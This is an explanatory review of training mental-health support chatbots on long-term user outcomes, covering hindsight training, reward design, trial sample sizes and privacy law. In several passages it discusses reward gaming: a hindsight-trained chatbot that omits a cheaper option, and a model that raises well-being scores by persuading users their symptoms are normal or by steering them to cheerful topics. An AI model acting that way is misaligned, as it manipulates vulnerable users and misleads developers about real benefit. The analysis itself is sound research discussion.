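An A/B test that used only first ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots. The study is good evidence that training with hindsight can produce a better policy, because the researchers trained the policies and then tested them on real people. But the products were imaginary, the study took about five minutes, and it measured regret by whether participants returned a product they had never owned.

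### From televisions to a family quarrel

The world model in the shop example can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to simulate what happens after the woman stops speaking to her family, it would have to infer from her account alone whether her sister is cruel. It might predict relief or loneliness, and a policy trained on those predictions would learn the world model's assumptions about family breakdowns.

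RLHS also assumes that a conversation matters only through what the person does next. That assumption suits shopping, where the chatbot's job is to help someone choose. In emotional support, feeling less alone can be a benefit even if the person does nothing differently. The conversation may also change what they want, so that they judge the outcome by different standards from those they had when they asked for help.

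People looking back on one choice also can't see how the alternatives would have turned out. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 without mentioning another suitable model for $770. The customer got what they asked for and had no reason to complain. The woman might likewise feel calmer after cutting off her family and never learn that her sister had thought she was away that week. Showing raters all the products solves this problem in a simulated shop, but nobody can show the woman what would have happened if she had phoned her sister.

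How long to wait is another problem. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight gets closer to the full truth as the rater sees further ahead, and they give a limit on the benefit or harm that the rater could still miss:

largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

N is the number of time steps the rater sees, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9 and weekly rewards range from 0 to 1. A follow-up after four weeks could then miss up to 5.9 of a possible 10 points, while a follow-up after a year could miss only 0.04. The proof also assumes that the rater judges what they have seen by their true preferences, but believing something false for a year could prevent that.

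*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a much earlier outcome, the user's next message, as hindsight on the model's reply. If the user complains, the method compares how likely the model would have been to write each word with and without the complaint as input, and penalises the words that become less likely. This is useful for a misunderstanding that the user corrects at once, but it can't detect harm that appears a month later.

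Users who are let down don't always complain. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small shopping agent learned from the reactions of simulated customers, some of whom gave up politely. In three of five runs, the agent counted one to three of these polite exits as successes on the first night of training. Test scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. Someone who thanks a chatbot for trying to help and then closes the app in despair could mislead it in the same way.

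### What makers of support chatbots reward

No published experiment seems to have trained a support chatbot on real users' later symptoms, well-being or regret. Researchers have mostly used substitutes they can score immediately. Wang and colleagues used a simulated person's mood. *Empathy-R1* (2025) rewards a set format and the predicted quality of the answer. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* describes a chatbot that learns from real exchanges, but its reward is the change in quality from one exchange to the next. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used a reward based on a clinical rubric. The trained model beat the original in 77% of 60 paired tests, in which psychiatrists played the patients.

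Outcome-based training has progressed further with simpler health goals. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) cites trials that used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about medication and exercise. Researchers can count pills and steps every day, whereas recovery from depression is slow and has many causes.

Slingshot AI, which makes a support chatbot called Ash, comes closest to claiming that it trains on outcomes. Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article by the company's cloud supplier, states that Ash improves by analysing "conversation outcomes and user behavior". But the signals it lists are clinicians' comparisons, users' ratings, return visits, cues in users' wording and another language model's scores. Clinicians' comparisons count most and the list contains no symptom scores, so this is mainly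 clinician feedback with some first-person feedback. Clinicians may choose replies they expect to help in the long run, but they are still predicting the outcome.

Rewarding return visits also seems at odds with the design principles in Slingshot AI's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, which include discouraging extensive use and encouraging time with other people. A model could follow these principles and still earn return visits if people came back for short, useful conversations, but the company hasn't published enough detail to check whether this happens.

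Slingshot collects the kind of data that outcome-based training would need. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 Ash users for ten weeks. Hull works for Slingshot. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell from 15.5 to 10.2. Nebius reports that 76% of users had fewer depression symptoms, but Hull and colleagues put 48% of users in a group that barely changed.

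The study had no control group, so it can't show that Ash caused the improvement. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, written by a consultant to Slingshot, makes the same point. The study also didn't test any change in training, so even if Ash helps people, we don't know whether its reward for return visits contributed.

### Why outcomes make a difficult reward

Suppose the woman exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot over a month and ends the month less depressed. A new job and better weather may also have helped. The developer has only one measure of her improvement and has to work out how much each of the chatbot's replies contributed to it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, and they name this credit-assignment problem as one reason developers rely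 on quick ratings instead.

A simulation can avoid this problem. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated business that researchers can return to a chosen morning. They then run four versions of the future from the same history, with the same random events, so any difference comes from the agent's decisions. Researchers cannot rerun the woman's month in this way.

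People who fare badly may also stop answering follow-up questions. In an invented example, policy A leaves every user 2 points better off. Policy B leaves 80% of users 3 points better off and 20% of them 5 points worse off, an average gain of 1.4. If 60% of those who improved answer the follow-up, but only 10% of those who got worse do, B's measured gain is 2.7 points. Training on the answers would favour B, partly because the people it harms are less likely to answer.

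Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 user records and included only people with at least one follow-up. Many of the others were ineligible for other reasons, possibly including mild symptoms or a high risk of suicide, so we can't tell how much dropout made the results look better. The Hemingway Report says 47% of participants did not complete all the assessments.

Natural recovery is another obstacle. Ash users had to have at least moderate depression or anxiety to enter the study, so many would probably have improved anyway. Their depression scores fell by 30% in six weeks. Hull and colleagues compare the results with control groups in psychotherapy trials, whose symptoms improved by 16% on average. The comparison is helpful, but the people in those groups had not answered an advertisement for an app and then stayed long enough to complete a follow-up.

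Training on later outcomes can also reward a model for natural recovery. If a model suggests breathing exercises mainly on people's worst days, their mood will usually be better a week later, and training will credit the exercises. Training could also penalise a model for problems it didn't cause. Heavy ChatGPT use is linked to loneliness, for example, but may not cause it. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* describes a 2026 analysis that followed people over time. The researchers suggest that earlier links between AI use and depression may have come from other differences between users.

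Finally, a model could learn to improve someone's score without helping them. It might persuade users that their symptoms are normal just before they fill in a questionnaire, or encourage them to expect less from life. It could also influence whether they regret a conversation, since Claude users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and rated those conversations well. A separate organisation could send the questionnaires, and the developer could add records such as hospital visits, but neither would prevent a model from changing how someone sees their own life over several months.

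### How many people a comparison needs

Random assignment deals with natural recovery, but the effects are small, so it takes many people to see them. For two equal groups, the number in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When d is 0.1, n is about 1,570.

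| Difference to detect | People per group | Enrolment per group if half answer the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Changing the model could plausibly have an effect of 0.1, since monitoring psychotherapy clients has a benefit of about 0.15. If the people who do worst drop out, enrolling more people restores the sample size but does not remove the bias.

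Developers need fewer people if they also measure them at the start. If first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the requirement by about half, to 800 per group. Comparing more policies raises the requirement. To compare ten policies with one another, with a strict correction for the 45 comparisons, a developer would need about 3,370 people per policy.

Hull and colleagues calculated that 300 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.16, which is correct for a change within one group. If they had split the same 300 people between two versions of Ash, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.32 or more. Finding out which model improves users more therefore takes many more people than detecting an improvement of the same size within one group.

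OpenAI or Google could quickly find 3,140 willing users, though a start-up might struggle. But a trial with that many users takes weeks and gives only one comparison between two finished policies, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model thousands of times.

### Making better use of scarce outcomes

A developer can learn more by randomly assigning each user to a policy for the whole month than by randomising individual replies. Suppose each user receives 100 replies, and getting 100 warm replies instead of 100 neutral ones improves well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, with each warm reply contributing equally. If the developer randomly makes each reply warm or neutral, nearly everyone gets between 40 and 60 warm ones, so the mix hardly differs between users. The developer would then need about 314,000 people to detect the effect, compared with 3,140 if half the users got only warm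 replies and half got only neutral ones. However, by comparing whole policies, the developer would learn which one is better but not which of its replies helped.

Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Each reply then earns the change in the prediction:

extra reward = predicted outcome after the reply − predicted outcome before it

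Suppose the model first predicts a 40% chance that the woman will be glad of her decision in a month. The prediction rises to 50% after one reply and falls to 45% after the next, so the replies earn 10 and −5 points. If she later reports that she is glad, the final reward is 100 − 45 = 55. The total is 60, which is the real outcome minus the starting estimate. Errors in the intermediate predictions cancel out, so they don't change which conversations score highest overall. But if she never answers and the developer uses the last prediction as the outcome, an error in that prediction changes the total.

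The predictions may also be weak. Among Ash users, ratings of the working alliance after two weeks accounted for only about 9% of the variation in later improvement in depression. Tieleman, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict PHQ-9 scores from conversations with a mental health app, because many users don't complete the questionnaire. This could fill gaps in the data, but the 3,111 real scores came from people who did complete it, so the predictions may be least reliable for those who didn't. A predicted score would also be easy to exploit as a reward, because a policy could steer users towards cheerful subjects and make their messages look less depressed.

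Asking users later whether they stand by a decision leaves more of the judgement to them. The developer could ask a random sample rather than wait for complaints, and could offer "too early to say" as an answer. Hull and colleagues had users name three goals at the start and report their progress later, which also avoids imposing one idea of well-being on everyone. But people justify decisions they can't reverse, and a decision based on good advice can still turn out badly. The answers are probably most useful for decisions whose results the user can see, such as sending an angry message.

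Outcomes may be more useful for auditing a reward model than for training a policy directly. A developer could run a trial of several policies, have the reward model score all the conversations, and check whether the policies with higher scores left people better off. If the reward model gave higher scores to a warmer version that did nothing for well-being, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the developer would know not to trust it on warmth. The developer would need to compare randomly assigned policies, because within a single policy, happier people may have conversations that score better. Each major audit would also need new participants, because repeated adjustments to pass the same test would turn it into another training signal.

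### Consent and privacy

Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little data as possible. They accept that measuring well-being could encourage surveillance, but point out that companies already train on engagement, which affects users' lives without anyone checking how.

Agreeing to use a chatbot is different from agreeing to let a company train on the conversation, assign a policy at random or ask about symptoms a month later. A person in crisis may accept all of these just to reach the chatbot. Developers could ask for permission when the person is calm, and provide the same support to anyone who refuses. If someone later withdraws consent, the company can delete the conversation but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model. The sister, whose behaviour the conversation describes, has no say in how it is used.

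Even with names removed, the data can't be fully anonymous during the month between a conversation and its follow-up questionnaire, because the developer has to keep a link between the two. Hull and colleagues obtained opt-in consent to use de-identified data, but withheld the transcripts from other researchers because they were sensitive. Withholding them protects users but prevents outsiders from checking which replies came before an improvement.

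By their own accounts, companies use different safeguards. Talkspace built its model from anonymised records that users had agreed to share, including diagnoses and appointment notes, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. SonderMind (2026), a therapy company, says it doesn't train on transcripts, but reduces each session to the techniques and structure of the exchange and discards the details of the person's life. Discarding those details is safer, but a model that learns from outcomes may need them, since the same advice can help one family and harm another.

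The legal rules depend on who runs the chatbot. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually does not cover general chatbots and wellness apps. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that collect data unlawfully. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on children's data that the company had collected without parental consent.

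States have added their own rules. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts the sale and sharing of users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions. *Red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (Moen, 2026), a checklist published by an app maker, lists selling what users type as a warning sign. But a ban on selling data doesn't necessarily stop a company from training its own model on it.

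The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data extra protection. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it, and people can withdraw their consent. Data that the company can still link to a person through a code count as personal data, so the regulation would cover most follow-up studies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.
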